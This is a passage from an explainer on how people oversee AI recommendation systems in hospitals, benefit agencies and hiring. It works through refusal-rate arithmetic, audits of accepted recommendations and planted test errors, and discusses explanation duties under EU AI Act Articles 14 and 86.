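| How often do they refuse, and how often are they right? | Counts for each doctor, and a check of some accepted recommendations | Counts for each office, and the results of appeals |
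| Who must explain the result, and to whom? | The managers, to the patient's family and a regulator | The agency, to the claimant and a court |

Answering the second question requires evidence from outside the system. A doctor who reads only the model's summary can check whether the recommendation fits the summary, but not whether the summary left out a blood test.

The third question needs some arithmetic, because a refusal rate means little by itself. Every mistake that an overseer catches is a refusal, so

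share of mistakes caught ≤ refusal rate / error rate

The hospital doctor sees 3,200 recommendations over ten shifts, of which 32 are wrong if the error rate is 1 percent. If she refused four recommendations, she caught at most four of the 32 errors, or one in eight, however careful she was. The Polish clerks' refusal rate would look very bad if the program was wrong 10 percent of the time, but quite reasonable if it was wrong 0.5 percent of the time.

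A higher refusal rate is not necessarily better. Here are four overseers who each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong:

| Overseer | Refusals | Wrong recommendations refused | Right recommendations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses rarely but well | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses 5 percent at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| Refuses 5 percent with some skill | 50 | 25 | 25 |

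The last two overseers would look identical in a report that gave only refusal rates. Whether the fourth is better than the second depends on what happens after a refusal. If a refusal reverses the recommendation, the fourth overseer corrects 25 mistakes and makes 25 new ones. If it sends the case to a colleague for a careful review, she catches 25 mistakes and causes 25 unnecessary checks, which is probably worthwhile in an emergency department.

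A manager who set a target for refusals would make these numbers useless, because doctors could refuse a few discharges just to meet it. It would be better to measure how many mistakes get through by having a second doctor read the full records of 300 patients whose discharge the first doctor had accepted. At five minutes each, this would take 25 hours. If the second doctor found no mistakes, the true rate would probably be below about 1 percent. That could still mean three patients per shift, so a hospital worried about rare but fatal mistakes would need a larger sample.

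Another method is to plant mistakes. Airport scanners sometimes show staff an image of a weapon in a bag that contains none, to see whether they notice. A hospital could add a few wrong recommendations to the doctor's list, as long as the software withdrew each one before anybody sent the patient home. This would directly measure whether doctors catch the software's mistakes, whereas Article 14 only requires the supplier to make catching them possible.

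The European Commission's *Article 86* helps with the fourth question. It requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to give anyone seriously affected by the system's output, on request, a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Placing this duty on the organization is sensible because its managers know how many cases each overseer handles and can change that number, while the overseer may not know how the model works or how often it is wrong. A hospital that answers "a doctor reviewed the recommendation" should expect to be asked how long she had, what information she could see and when she last rejected a recommendation.

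The Vienna employer would do badly on all four questions. The recruiter could have opened the bookkeeper's application, but he had 219 others to reject and only the ranking to judge by. If he has never moved an applicant up the list, nothing suggests he would have done so for her. The accurate explanation would be that the software rejected her and the employer had decided to let it reject applicants.
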